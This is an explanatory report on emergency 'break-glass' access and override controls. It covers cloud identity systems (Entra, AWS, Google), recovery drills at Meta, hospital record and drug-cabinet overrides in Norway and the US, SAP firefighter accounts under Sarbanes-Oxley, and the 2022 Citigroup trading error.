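Many companies use their own login service to confirm users' identities for Microsoft's systems, an arrangement called federation. If that service fails, the company's administrators may be unable to sign in to Microsoft's systems. Microsoft therefore wants emergency accounts to be cloud-only, meaning they exist only in Entra and no outside system has to confirm them.

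If every administrator's second proof of identity is a phone call or text message, a mobile network failure can keep them all from signing in. Microsoft tells customers to use a different sign-in method for the emergency accounts, preferably a passkey, which can be stored on a small physical security key. The other option is a digital certificate.

Customers can also set Conditional Access policies, such as one that refuses any login from a device the company doesn't manage. A badly written policy can lock out every administrator, leaving nobody able to correct it. Microsoft recommends putting the emergency accounts in their own group and exempting that group from every policy that could block a sign-in. This removes a layer of defence from the organisation's most powerful accounts, so their safety depends heavily on the security key.

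Microsoft gives conflicting advice on whether to exempt emergency accounts from multi-factor authentication. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop guide, recommends exempting at least one account altogether. The main Entra guidance doesn't, and recommends passkeys and certificates partly because they satisfy Microsoft's mandatory requirement for a second factor. In the Microsoft forum thread *MFA required for Global Admin without Conditional Access or PIM enforcement* (schiachris, 2026), a user asked about an emergency account that ran into this requirement, and another member replied that there was no supported way to exempt it. A company that follows the workshop guide and puts only a long password in its safe might discover during an outage that the password isn't enough to sign in.

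Google warns that a short-lived credential becomes a "time bomb" in a long outage, since the service that would renew it may be down. It advises making emergency credentials last longer than any outage the company expects. This adds risk, and security engineers generally prefer credentials that expire quickly because a thief then has little time to use them. If the company issues emergency credentials on a fixed schedule, an outage may also begin just as the current ones are about to expire.

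### When nobody is left to approve

Entra distinguishes active roles, which holders can use immediately, from eligible roles, which they must first activate. Activation gives just-in-time access, meaning permission that someone requests and that expires after a limited time. A customer can require another person to approve each activation.

Suppose the payments company makes all its top administrators eligible instead of active, so that a stolen login is of little immediate use. It also requires approval for every activation but forgets to name any approvers. By default, Entra then treats administrators with active roles as the approvers, but there aren't any. Anyone who requests activation needs approval from an active administrator, and nobody can become one without that same approval. The company is locked out of its own administration, even though every server is working and all its staff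 may be available.

The same thing happens if the company names approvers but later removes all their accounts, perhaps as they leave. Each of these settings seems prudent on its own, so the deadlock is easy to miss. Without a working emergency account, the company has to ask Microsoft's support staff for help, and the workshop guide warns of extended downtime. An emergency account with a permanently active role resolves the deadlock because its holder can sign in and correct the settings without anyone's approval.

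### Should emergency permission be permanent?

This is why Microsoft wants the emergency role to be permanently active, which guards against lockout. *The Data Enclave Advantage* instead proposes temporary, jointly approved access to guard against theft and misuse.

The paper's evidence against standing emergency accounts is weak. It blames a breach at Microsoft on an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but elsewhere it describes that account as an old test account that had accumulated rights over time. The breach is a good argument against forgotten accounts, and an emergency account could become one if nobody watched it. But it is little evidence against emergency accounts whose owners lock up the credentials and receive an alert at every sign-in.

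Accounts with permanent permission can also require more than one person to use them. Microsoft's workshop guide keeps the passwords in places that take several people to open, and AWS's division of password and token has a similar effect. The second person's check happens at the safe instead of in the approval software, so it still works when the software is down. The disadvantage is that the person at the safe agrees to everything the account can do, whereas an approver in a just-in-time system can agree to one specific request for one hour.

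AWS has an emergency procedure for failures of IAM Identity Center, the service through which a company's staff sign in to its AWS accounts. The customer creates an emergency role in advance and links it to an empty group. When the service fails, an administrator of the company's own login service turns on a direct route to AWS and adds trusted users to the group. AWS's *Emergency failover process* lets those users request access by email or chat.

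On ordinary days, then, no one in the group has a login worth stealing. But AWS notes that this route only works if the company's login service and part of AWS's permission system are still running. If the company doesn't want to depend on its login service, AWS directs it to break-glass accounts instead.

Separate approvers are more useful when an attacker has taken over the account. AWS Backup, which stores spare copies of a customer's data, has a recovery route for this:

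1. In advance, the customer names a team of approvers and links the team to the vault that holds the copies.
2. After a takeover, someone at the company requests access to the vault from a clean account, which may be outside the organisation's usual group of accounts.
3. The approvers see the request in a separate portal. When enough of them agree, AWS shares the vault with the clean account.
4. The company starts restoring its data without waiting to regain control of the old account.

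According to AWS, even an attacker with root access can't prevent this. But the approvers are users of IAM Identity Center, so the route probably wouldn't help if that service were down. AWS also advises customers to check regularly that the team has enough active members to reach its threshold, because otherwise they could face the same deadlock as in Entra.

Approval can be very slow if nobody has decided in advance who may give it. Under the UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process*, central engineers try to confirm each request with the people responsible for the system. The ministry warns that this may take days, weeks or months, and encourages teams to name the authorised people before an emergency.

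A company should probably have both kinds of access. Just-in-time access with several reachable approvers suits emergencies in which the login system still works. The company can keep a permanently active account, which two people must unlock together, for when that route fails.

### What the credential reaches

AWS recommends a similar order. An administrator who already has access to the affected account should make the repair. If none is available, someone can join a restricted emergency group through an urgent, temporary change. Break-glass users are mainly for failures of the login system or the loss of the whole team that runs it.

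Those users can reach almost everything, because they sign in to the organisation's management account and from there can take on an emergency role in every other account. The organisation's general restrictions don't apply to the management account, and AWS says the emergency roles must be able to bypass such controls too. A broad role is useful when nobody can predict what will break, but it lets a single stolen credential expose the whole organisation.

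To limit this, AWS recommends a separate process for each kind of failure, which it says reduces the temptation to use one general process for everything. If a mistake or an expired certificate breaks the link between the company's login service and AWS, the people who manage logins need access only to the account where they can repair the link. If the login service is down for four hours and a busy website needs more servers, an emergency administrator needs access to that website's account.

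The customer has to create these roles before an emergency, because the AWS service that creates them may be down too. AWS also recommends a rule that stops anyone from deleting or changing the roles.

Before a program with access to sensitive data can start, Google normally checks that a second engineer has reviewed the code and that a trusted system built it. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag to override this check, but must give a justification. Developers can also use the flag if the checking system itself breaks. Google keeps a separate rule that only the employees responsible for a service may run programs under its identity.

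The flag replaces a second person's approval with later scrutiny. Google can swap the unreviewed program for a reviewed one the next morning, so it can recover from most faulty repairs. But while the unreviewed program is running, it can read whatever the service can read. For some services that includes users' private data, and as with Povey's prototype, nobody can undo a disclosure.

For unusual actions that have no workflow, Barrett and colleagues suggest a second person's approval as the emergency path. That person might approve an engineer's temporary membership of a powerful group. This is slower than a flag, but a colleague hears the reason before the engineer acts.

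### Where someone can use it

Google usually uses zero trust networking, which checks the user and the device every time they request access, even inside the office. If the checking system fails, Barrett and colleagues recommend letting engineers bypass it only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical access controls. Normally, only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running should be able to use this bypass.

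They acknowledge the irony of relying on a trusted location as the fallback for a system designed to distrust locations. This is still sensible, because someone on another continent who has stolen a password would also have to get into a guarded room.

A single guarded room can be too far away, as it may have been for some of Facebook's engineers. For remote access, Google puts self-contained copies of critical services on racks of machines in different parts of the world. In a global outage, engineers start with whichever racks they can reach and work outwards from there. Engineers in different regions may make conflicting repairs because none of them has complete information, but they don't have to wait for worldwide communications to return.

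Microsoft asks customers to use emergency accounts only from designated secure computers. This protects the credentials from malware on ordinary laptops, but customers should make sure the secure computers can start without the network or login service that has failed.

### How it raises the alarm

People should almost never use an emergency account, so the alarm can be simple. Microsoft's example searches the sign-in records for the emergency accounts' IDs. If it finds any, it sends other administrators a critical alert by email, text message or phone. They then have to find out whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

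AWS suggests checking each use of emergency access against the company's list of current incidents and alerting the security team if none matches. It also recommends recording failed attempts, which may be the first sign that somebody is trying a stolen password. When a Google developer uses the emergency flag, the system notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service, and keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code. Notifying both teams helps if the developer belongs to one of them.

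The alarm needs protection here, as it did for the delayed credential. The first alert must go out before an emergency administrator can switch alerting off, and it must reach people outside that administrator's control. AWS's design sends the records to a separate account, which makes them harder to erase. But an outage that stops the alerting service could still delay the alert about a sign-in, and people are most likely to use these accounts during emergencies.

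### Testing it and putting it back

Microsoft tells customers to test emergency accounts at least every 90 days and when IT staff change. Testers warn the security monitoring team before they sign in, carry out an administrative task and check that the alarm goes off. They also update the list of authorised people. Microsoft also tells customers to change the safe combinations regularly, and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

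Frequent tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. Suppose an account has a 10% chance each year of developing a fault, such as a new policy that blocks it. With a test every 90 days, a fault stays hidden for about 45 days on average, so the account is broken about 1.2% of the time. Without tests, the account has a 41% chance of being broken after five years. The token can also fail, and AWS's *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* reminds customers to replace battery-powered ones regularly.

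After an emergency, someone has to turn off the emergency access. In AWS's design, that means removing everyone from the normally empty group. Google's system checks running programs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners of any that don't meet the current rules, including those started under the emergency flag. This gives the owners a reason to replace a temporary repair.

Tests also have to include the people who would use the emergency path. Google warns that stress and unfamiliar tools can make the path useless even when the technology works, as the smart card in 2012 suggests, so it tries to make emergency work resemble ordinary work. Its engineers already used the Chrome browser for remote access, so Google added an emergency mode to Chrome extensions instead of giving them a separate tool. Google also recommends setting a maximum time between exercises, though a team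 leader may excuse someone who regularly does equivalent work.

Testing one account won't reveal every circular dependency. Before its 2021 outage, Facebook ran "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped with the restart because staff had practised increasing the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts during the outage, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. But staff had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so they hadn't tested how it would affect their repair tools.

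Meta, Facebook's parent company, now looks for such dependencies more systematically. Meta (2022) describes BellJar, a tool that runs infrastructure software under worst-case conditions to find out what it depends on to recover. By 2026, Meta was using BellJar to test changes before they went live (Meta, 2026). Its engineers assume they will still miss some dependencies, so they have also built a recovery kit that can start the basic services all the others rely on.

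In their largest drills, Meta's engineers cut the power to an entire region, a group of data centres that share power and network connections, without any preparation immediately beforehand. They worked up to this in stages, starting with regions not yet in service and copies of live ones, then the newest and smallest live regions, and finally large ones.

The engineers also found a fault in the software that coordinates a shutdown. Its signal telling programs to stop also stopped the software itself, which left other programs running with nothing to shut them down. The engineers fixed this by making the software ignore the signal.

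A drill on this scale can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, so Meta decided in advance what it would tolerate. It would accept brief errors and a limited number of failed racks, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting disruption outside the region. The payments company could run a much smaller drill by disabling the normal login on a test copy of its database and asking the engineer on duty to restore service using only what is in the safe. The company would then learn whether the engineer knows how to use the smart card.

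## How do hospitals let staff override record restrictions and drug checks?

The alarm on a cloud customer's emergency account is useful because people almost never sign in to that account. Hospitals, by contrast, give overrides to hundreds or thousands of staff, who use them every day, often for reasons that are clearly not emergencies.

One common override lets staff open a patient record that the system would otherwise block them from seeing. Another lets them open a drug drawer before a pharmacist has checked the order. Both skip someone's approval, but the main worry with records is that staff will look out of curiosity, while with drugs it is that a nurse acting in good faith will take the wrong one.

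### Why hospitals rarely refuse outright

Hospitals are reluctant to block access because a mistaken refusal can kill a patient, as in Povey's story of the stormy night. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues give the same reason in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021). Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), adds that care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict access rules. A patient may arrive with one diagnosis, get another after a blood test, and move to a ward whose staff had no reason to read the record that morning.

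In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis on access to Norwegian hospital records, Hystad (2014) compares hospitals with railway signalling and nuclear plants. The usual rule in those systems is to refuse when in doubt, but in health care it is to allow.

Some evidence suggests that refusing staff access gets in the way of care. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said missing access had prevented them from doing tasks. In another survey, 37% of hospital staff had put off work because of access controls, and 25% hadn't looked at a patient's record before providing care. Slow logins may explain part of the second result, so it doesn't show how much harm the access rules themselves did.

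Allowing overrides greatly weakens security. Anyone who can override alone is a separate group of one in the access structure, like the emergency password at the payments company. Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway had 6,576 users of its record system in October 2012. If all of them could override, and each login had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, there would be a 99.9% chance of at least one being stolen that year. A hospital therefore has to limit how much one account can open and detect unusual use, because it can't rely on keeping thieves out of every account.

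### What the clinician sees

Hystad describes the screens in a record system made by DIPS, Norway's largest supplier to hospitals. Normally, staff get access because of a decision somebody has already made about the patient's care. The Norwegian standard for such systems gives the example of a surgeon who orders a check-up for a year after the operation. A different doctor does the check-up, and the surgeon's earlier decision serves as the approval that opens the record for that doctor. The DIPS system also opens records automatically for staff on the patient's ward, or when the patient has an outpatient appointment or is on the operating list.

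Sometimes none of these conditions applies. A patient might phone with a question months after going home, for example, and the person who answers has no current link to them. That person can then grant themselves access:

1. The system shows a list of reasons, which depends on the user's role and the hospital's rules. It may include a call from the patient, a query from another clinician, research, teaching or quality control.
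2. The user picks a reason and can explain it in a text field.
3. The record opens, and the access lasts for one day.
4. The system adds an entry to a log that it keeps only for this kind of access.

DIPS calls this "green light" access. It is a general exception for legitimate work that the rule writers did not foresee, and most of its use is unrelated to emergencies.

A separate "blue light" function is for real emergencies. The user has to type a reason instead of picking one, and can then see nearly all of the patient's medical data. A hospital can withhold some documents, for example by hiding certain psychiatric notes from staff who treat physical illness. Blue-light access has its own log, and under the Norwegian health sector's information security code, hospitals are to follow up every use as a deviation from normal practice.

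Norwegian record systems have other safeguards. Some make the user enter their password again, which helps stop people from using a screen that a colleague left open on a busy ward. Some open only one part of the record at a time, so the user has to repeat the override to see more. This slows down curious employees, but also doctors who don't yet know which part matters.

Norwegian patients can have all or part of their record blocked, and a hospital can let selected staff open blocked documents for patient safety. New York's rules, by contrast, don't allow an override after a refusal.

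### What American law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American law on the privacy of medical information. Its Security Rule covers electronic records. According to eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the federal government's online edition of the rule, hospitals must establish "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency" and implement them as needed.

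This requirement doesn't define an emergency, specify who may act, or include a time limit. A hospital might meet it with an on-screen button or with a sealed password for when the normal login fails. The word "necessary" is the only limit on how much the emergency path should reveal, and the rule doesn't explain how to judge what is necessary.

The rule makes the emergency procedure "required", but automatic logoff and encryption are only "addressable". A hospital may choose a reasonable alternative to an addressable measure if it documents why.

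Two neighbouring requirements provide some accountability. Every user must have a unique name or number, so an emergency login shared by a whole ward is hard to justify. Hospitals must also have ways to "record and examine activity" in their systems, but the rule doesn't set a deadline for reviewing overrides or specify how many must be reviewed.

If staff share their unique logins, an override can be logged under the wrong person's name. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that staff in two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords.

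The American government plans to amend the HIPAA Security Rule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026), the health department has moved its target for the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, and that date could change again. In the meantime, hospitals must follow the existing rule.

### When the exception becomes routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system to see how staff used its exceptions. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also thought it infeasible to audit the logs for misuse, partly because of their size and partly because many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

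Hystad gives figures from Rostad's later thesis, which covered one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. Staff used the general exception for 17% of record openings and the emergency exception for 0.07%. The counts given for these are 54,096 and 67, which imply totals of about 318,000 and 96,000, so the two percentages can't be shares of the same total. The most likely explanation is that both counts are of patients, and that 17% is a share of openings but 0.07% is a share of patients. In that case, staff used the general exception for more than half of the patients whose records they opened that month.

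The general exception was also common at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where it accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened, according to a 2008 study that Hystad cites. About a third of the people who used it most didn't consciously choose a reason. Of the 17 frequent users the researchers interviewed, about half found it irritating and the rest had got used to it.

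Hystad obtained newer figures from Sørlandet Hospital, which introduced access based on care decisions in 2012 to fit the rules more closely to actual treatment. In August and September 2013, staff still opened records by exception 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day.

| Reason recorded at Sørlandet, August–September 2013 | Openings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
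| Query from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Finishing work after treatment | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Document requests from public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Query from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Emergency ("blue light") | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |

Most of this use looks like office work. Secretaries used an exception about 20 times each on average in the two months, compared with seven or eight times for doctors. The hospital's 588 secretaries made about 11,700 of the openings, more than twice as many as its doctors. Nurses were the largest group of users but weren't among the twelve job titles that used exceptions most.

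If checking one entry takes five minutes, the hospital would need about 46 hours of work a day to check all 550 entries, or six full-time people every day of the week. Checking only the three emergency entries would take about 15 minutes a day. Keeping two logs lets the hospital examine every emergency, even if nobody can examine all the routine exceptions. If staff had only one override for everything, reviewers would have to find the three emergencies among the 550 entries each day.

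Hospitals can't solve the problem by reading the full access log instead of relying on exceptions, because the full log is much larger. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System logged more than 4 million record accesses in one week.

The reasons in the Norwegian logs are also hard to check. "Query from the patient" could be true of almost any opening, and a phone call may leave no other trace. Hystad asked a panel of staff to rank the problems with the system, and they put reasons missing from the list near the top. The panel agreed only weakly on the order, so the ranking shouldn't be relied on much. If no reason on the list fits, a user has to pick a wrong one to get on with their work. Some of the panel's proposed improvements would make the log worse. One was a standard reason that a user could set once and apply to every record, which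 would save time but make the reason worthless to a reviewer. Another was access for longer than a day, which would reduce repeated entries about the same patient but leave the record open to someone who might no longer need it.

Rostad and Edsberg suggested that the log would be better used to improve the normal access rules. The informative reasons showed which kinds of work the rules had missed, and changing the rules to cover that work would make those exceptions unnecessary. At Sørlandet, for example, secretaries presumably opened many records to answer insurers and public bodies. If registering an insurer's letter gave the secretary handling it access to only the record it concerned, the hospital could remove up to 13% of its exceptions, and reviewers could look up the letter behind each opening.

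Hospitals can also reduce the number of exceptions with much less effort by giving everybody more access in the first place. Sørlandet did this to some extent, giving staff wider access than it had originally wanted, partly to protect patients and partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Wider access lowers the override rate, but it doesn't protect the records any better, and a curious employee no longer has to give a reason. A low override rate may therefore mean either that a hospital's rules fit the work well or that it has hardly any rules.

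### When the log puts off the wrong people

Hospitals that allow access first and check it later rely on the possibility of a log review to deter staff from misusing it. Hystad mentions a survey in which 17.6% of respondents admitted to having read a record without a professional reason.

But the log can also deter staff from reading information they need. In the same survey, 5.1% had at least once avoided reading information they ought to have read because the system would record it. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed for their work. Hystad's panel also said that granting themselves access made them feel mistrusted and as if they were doing something illegal.

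These are self-reports, and the surveys don't show whether any patient came to harm. They are still a reason to word the warning screen carefully. A warning about dismissal might stop some snooping, but it might also make a junior doctor hesitate in an emergency. It would probably be better to use the screen to tell staff which uses are proper and that somebody reviews them, and to leave warnings about dismissal to the training course.

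### Showing only what the emergency needs

A blue-light override usually opens nearly everything, although a doctor treating a severe allergic reaction probably doesn't need the notes from a patient's marriage counselling. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a system that would disclose only the parts of the record relevant to the emergency. It would work as follows:

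1. The clinician logs in and connects medical devices that measure such things as the patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. A biometric reading, such as a fingerprint, identifies the patient.
2. The software applies fixed rules to the measurements to decide which emergencies are present. Low blood oxygen, for example, would indicate hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body.
3. A table prepared in advance links each emergency to certain labels. Each episode of care in the patient's record carries one or more of these labels.
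4. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed digital token. The token names the clinician, the patient and the permitted labels, and it expires after a limited time.
5. The database releases only the episodes with a matching label, which the clinician sees as a short "Clinical Brief". The system logs the use of the token.

The measurements serve as the reason, so the clinician doesn't have to invent one. A reviewer can also check the measurements afterwards much more easily than a hurried sentence in a text box.

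Muslim and Grégoire tested the idea on artificial records with six kinds of emergency. From a record of 500 items, the system released between 35 items (7%) for low blood sugar and 110 (22%) for trauma. From a record of 1,000 items, it released 4.5% to 14.6%. The percentages fell because the number of relevant items grew by less than half while the record doubled in size.

The test measured how much information the system withheld, but not whether it withheld the right information. Nobody treated a patient with the brief, and the same table that selected the items also defined which ones were relevant. That table could easily fail on a real record. Suppose a man arrives unconscious after a car crash. He takes a blood thinner prescribed by a heart clinic, and the clinic's notes carry only a heart label. If the table doesn't link trauma to that label, the surgeon won't see the blood thinner,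 the most important fact in the record, and the omission would still be counted as a gain in privacy.

The system may also miss patients who need urgent treatment before their measurements change, for example after swallowing a slow-acting poison. It needs working devices, biometric identification and a connection to the authority that issues tokens, so it wouldn't help much in an outage. Muslim and Grégoire acknowledge that it relies on trusted central infrastructure and that its table of relevant labels doesn't adapt.

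The design also ignores the patient's consent settings in an emergency, so that an old or mistaken refusal can't block urgent care. This takes real control away from patients who have deliberately refused, as New York patients can, even if the brief is short.

A hospital could avoid the worst of these problems by giving the doctor the brief at once through the limited override, and requiring another click and a typed reason for the full override. Reviewers could then concentrate on the people who asked for more than the brief. The surgeon in the car-crash example would still have to suspect that something was missing, so every brief should probably include some facts, such as allergies and current medicines.

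### The drug cabinet

Many hospital wards keep medicines in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled cupboard with locked drawers. When a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist normally checks the order for problems such as a wrong dose, an allergy or a clash with another medicine. Once the pharmacist approves it, the nurse can select the drug under the patient's name and the right drawer opens.

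The nurse and the pharmacist therefore form a quorum of two, but unlike the five engineers at the payments company, they aren't interchangeable. The pharmacist knows things about drugs that the nurse may not, and the nurse can see the patient. If the pharmacist is busy, a second nurse can read the label aloud and catch a mix-up between two similar names, but is less likely than a pharmacist to notice a dangerous combination of drugs.

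The override lets the nurse take the drug without waiting for the pharmacist. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, reports that many studies found staff using the override more often than necessary. One of those studies, by Aschenbrenner and colleagues, describes how frequent non-urgent overrides put patients at risk by skipping the pharmacist's check. In 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee died after a nurse used an override and took the wrong drug from the cabinet.

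An override rate alone doesn't show how much of this risk is avoidable. Suppose that nurses at a hospital take 1,000 doses a day from the cabinets, 100 of them by override, and that one order in 200 contains a mistake a pharmacist would catch. One such mistake then gets through by override every two days. If only ten of the 100 overrides are urgent, sending the other 90 through the normal path would cut this to one mistake every 20 days. If 80 are urgent, as might be the case in an emergency department, sending the other 20 through the normal path would still leave two mistakes every five days, because most of the risk comes from patients who can't wait. The override rate is 10% in both cases, so someone has to judge how many of the overrides were urgent to tell them apart.

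Hospitals can also limit which drugs the override reaches. The decision rule from the payments example suggests that a drug belongs on the list if patients need it sooner than a pharmacist can check the order, and if waiting would do more harm than the mistakes the check prevents. An antidote to an opioid overdose and adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction clearly qualify, while a daily cholesterol tablet doesn't. For drugs between these, the answer depends on how quickly a pharmacist at that hospital can check orders. *Nurses’ perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* describes a policy at a group of hospitals in Qatar that patients should receive urgent medicines within 30 minutes of the doctor prescribing them. If a pharmacist reliably checks orders in ten minutes, many urgent drugs don't need an override. A small hospital with no pharmacist at night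 would need a longer list, or a pharmacist to check orders remotely.

Some non-urgent overrides happen because the normal path is slow or unclear. According to the review, Repella and colleagues pointed to conflicting procedures and confusion about which overrides are allowed, and poor training may contribute to both. Doctors sometimes enter orders late, which leaves the pharmacist with nothing to approve. Craswell and colleagues noted that queues at the cabinet can lead nurses to use workarounds, mainly overrides. This is plausible, since a nurse who has reached the front of the queue won't want to queue again when the order comes through.

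The nurses in Qatar had similar complaints. They generally found the wait for medicines acceptable, but 37 written comments complained of slow access, especially for urgent requests. Another 49 nurses disliked queueing, although nearly two-thirds of respondents rarely had to. In a 2008 survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, almost a third of frontline nurses always or frequently queued. Adding a second cabinet might therefore prevent more overrides than sending staff a written warning.

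Sixty of the nurses in Qatar wanted the cabinets to hold every drug their hospitals approve, which would save trips to the pharmacy. But if the override covered all those drugs, a nurse in a hurry could take the wrong one from a much larger selection. A hospital should therefore decide separately which drugs to stock and which to release without a check.

After-the-fact review works differently for drug overrides than for record access. A log may discourage someone who knows they are snooping, but not a nurse who believes they have the right drug. A reviewer can't undo an injection, but a pharmacist who looks at the order an hour later can still stop the second dose, which is a good reason to check overrides promptly instead of at the end of the month.

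A fixed list of drugs also ignores differences between patients, since a strong painkiller may be urgent for someone with a broken leg and routine for someone else. The review describes a proposal by Rhodes and colleagues to tie override access to the reason for giving the drug. As in Muslim and Grégoire's system, emergency access would depend on the patient's condition. Managers could also see why nurses were using the override and fix problems such as late orders or technical faults. But nurses would choose the reason themselves, and judging by the Norwegian logs, busy people will often pick whichever one gives them access.

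## How do financial firms handle emergency access and overridden limits?

Financial firms sometimes allow actions first and check them afterwards, although Povey thought the risk of fraud made financial systems a poor place to do so. The safeguards vary widely. An accountant who needs emergency rights normally has to get approval beforehand and have the work reviewed. A trader can often dismiss a warning with one click. In blockchain finance, a small group may be able to freeze or move other people's money without waiting for a vote.

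### Borrowing a firefighter account

Many large companies keep their books in software from SAP. They can set the software's permissions to separate duties, so that the person who adds a supplier can't also approve payments to it. Emergencies sometimes require someone to have access that these permissions normally block. *Performing the Emergency Access Session*, a lesson from SAP's training course, gives three examples: changing documents in an accounting period that has already closed, fixing critical technical errors, and recovering data urgently.

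For such cases, SAP sells a tool that lends the user a powerful account called a firefighter ID. Some companies call this firecall access. SAP's *Preparing Emergency Access Management* describes two people besides the borrower: an owner, who approves access to the ID, and a controller, who reviews what the borrower did with it. For an accountant at the payments company, the usual procedure would be:

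1. The accountant requests a firefighter ID for certain dates, and its owner approves the request.
2. When the emergency comes, the accountant logs in under their own name and selects the ID. They choose a reason code from a list, add a description and enter the actions they plan to take.
3. The system opens a new window in which the accountant works under the borrowed identity, and emails the controller that a session has begun. Nobody else can use that ID until the accountant logs off.
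4. The system logs the work. If the repair needs more than the accountant planned, they can add the extra actions to the description.
5. The controller reads the log afterwards and signs it off, asks the accountant for more information, or forwards it to another reviewer.

The owner approves access for a set period, so the accountant can start a session at three in the morning even if no approver can be reached. But an approval that lasts a year is close to standing access, so SAP's *Performing Firefighter IDs Review* describes a periodic check in which owners decide who should keep each ID.

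The log can reveal changes that someone later reversed. SAP's *Monitoring the Emergency Access Session* gives an example in which a user changed a supplier's house number and phone number, with the old and new values shown side by side. A dishonest accountant might replace a supplier's bank details with their own, wait for a payment and then restore the originals. The supplier's record would look normal by the end of the month, but a complete log would contain both changes.

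The borrowed identity makes the records harder to read because the accounting system's change history shows the firefighter ID instead of the accountant. A reviewer has to match the change to a session to find out who made it. This works because only one person can use the ID at a time and SAP tells customers to block direct logins with it. Without that block, someone who knew the password could log in without entering a reason code.

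SAP also offers a version in which users keep their own identity and receive an extra emergency role. Their names then appear in the change history, which makes them easier to hold accountable. But they log in as usual, and the system starts treating their work as an emergency session when they use a function that belongs to the role, so they may hardly notice that they are using emergency access.

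The central tool can also fail, so SAP provides a way to start a session directly on the accounting system. This removes one circular dependency, but it doesn't cover web browser sessions, for which SAP currently provides no detailed logs.

Other gaps depend on how the customer sets up the tool. Administrators can give someone a firefighter ID without the owner's approval, which removes the check beforehand. SAP stops people from acting as controller for an ID they use, and its support note *Firefighter user and controller/owner cannot be the same person* extends this to owners. But an ID may have no controller, and then the tool doesn't process its logs, according to SAP's *Firefighter logs are not processed when no controller is maintained*. Even with a controller, the tool can collect only what the accounting system records, and auditors have found companies where nobody reviewed the sessions.

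### Why auditors care

The U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* makes senior executives responsible for the controls behind a public company's accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days. They must also tell the auditors about serious deficiencies and any fraud by employees with a significant role in the controls. Management must assess each year whether the controls are effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor must report on that assessment.

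The Act doesn't mention firefighter accounts, but they bear on what auditors have to test. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American body that oversees auditors, requires them to evaluate the controls that address the risk of managers overriding other controls. This applies especially to accounting entries made at the end of a reporting period, when someone might adjust the results to meet a target. An accountant who uses a firefighter ID to change a closed period is making that sort of entry, with rights that bypass the usual separation of duties.

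A company with a single "material weakness", meaning a gap that could let a significant error into the accounts, can't call its controls effective, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. One unreviewed emergency session wouldn't necessarily be a material weakness, because another control might catch any error. But a company that can't show who used its firefighter IDs, or why, has little evidence that its controls work. SAP PRESS's *Emergency Access Management with SAP GRC* describes auditors checking that the stated reasons match the logged work.

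These rules give top executives a stronger personal reason to care whether anyone reads the log than HIPAA's logging requirement does for hospitals, because the executives have signed a statement about it and an outsider may check.

### A warning and a hard block

A trading system may stop a large order in two ways. A warning, or soft block, lets the trader continue after clicking a button. A hard block cancels the order, and the trader can't override it. Overriding a soft block therefore requires only one person's approval, and the trader who made a mistake in the order is the one who has to catch it.

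An error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, showed how weak this protection can be. A trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit cost more than $7,600, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total.

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company about £62 million in total, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened next. The trader checked the basket's value in one field on the screen. A data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and went ahead without checking the other fields, which displayed the correct total.

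At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warning messages, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A second window then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

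| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected others because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

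By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A major European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

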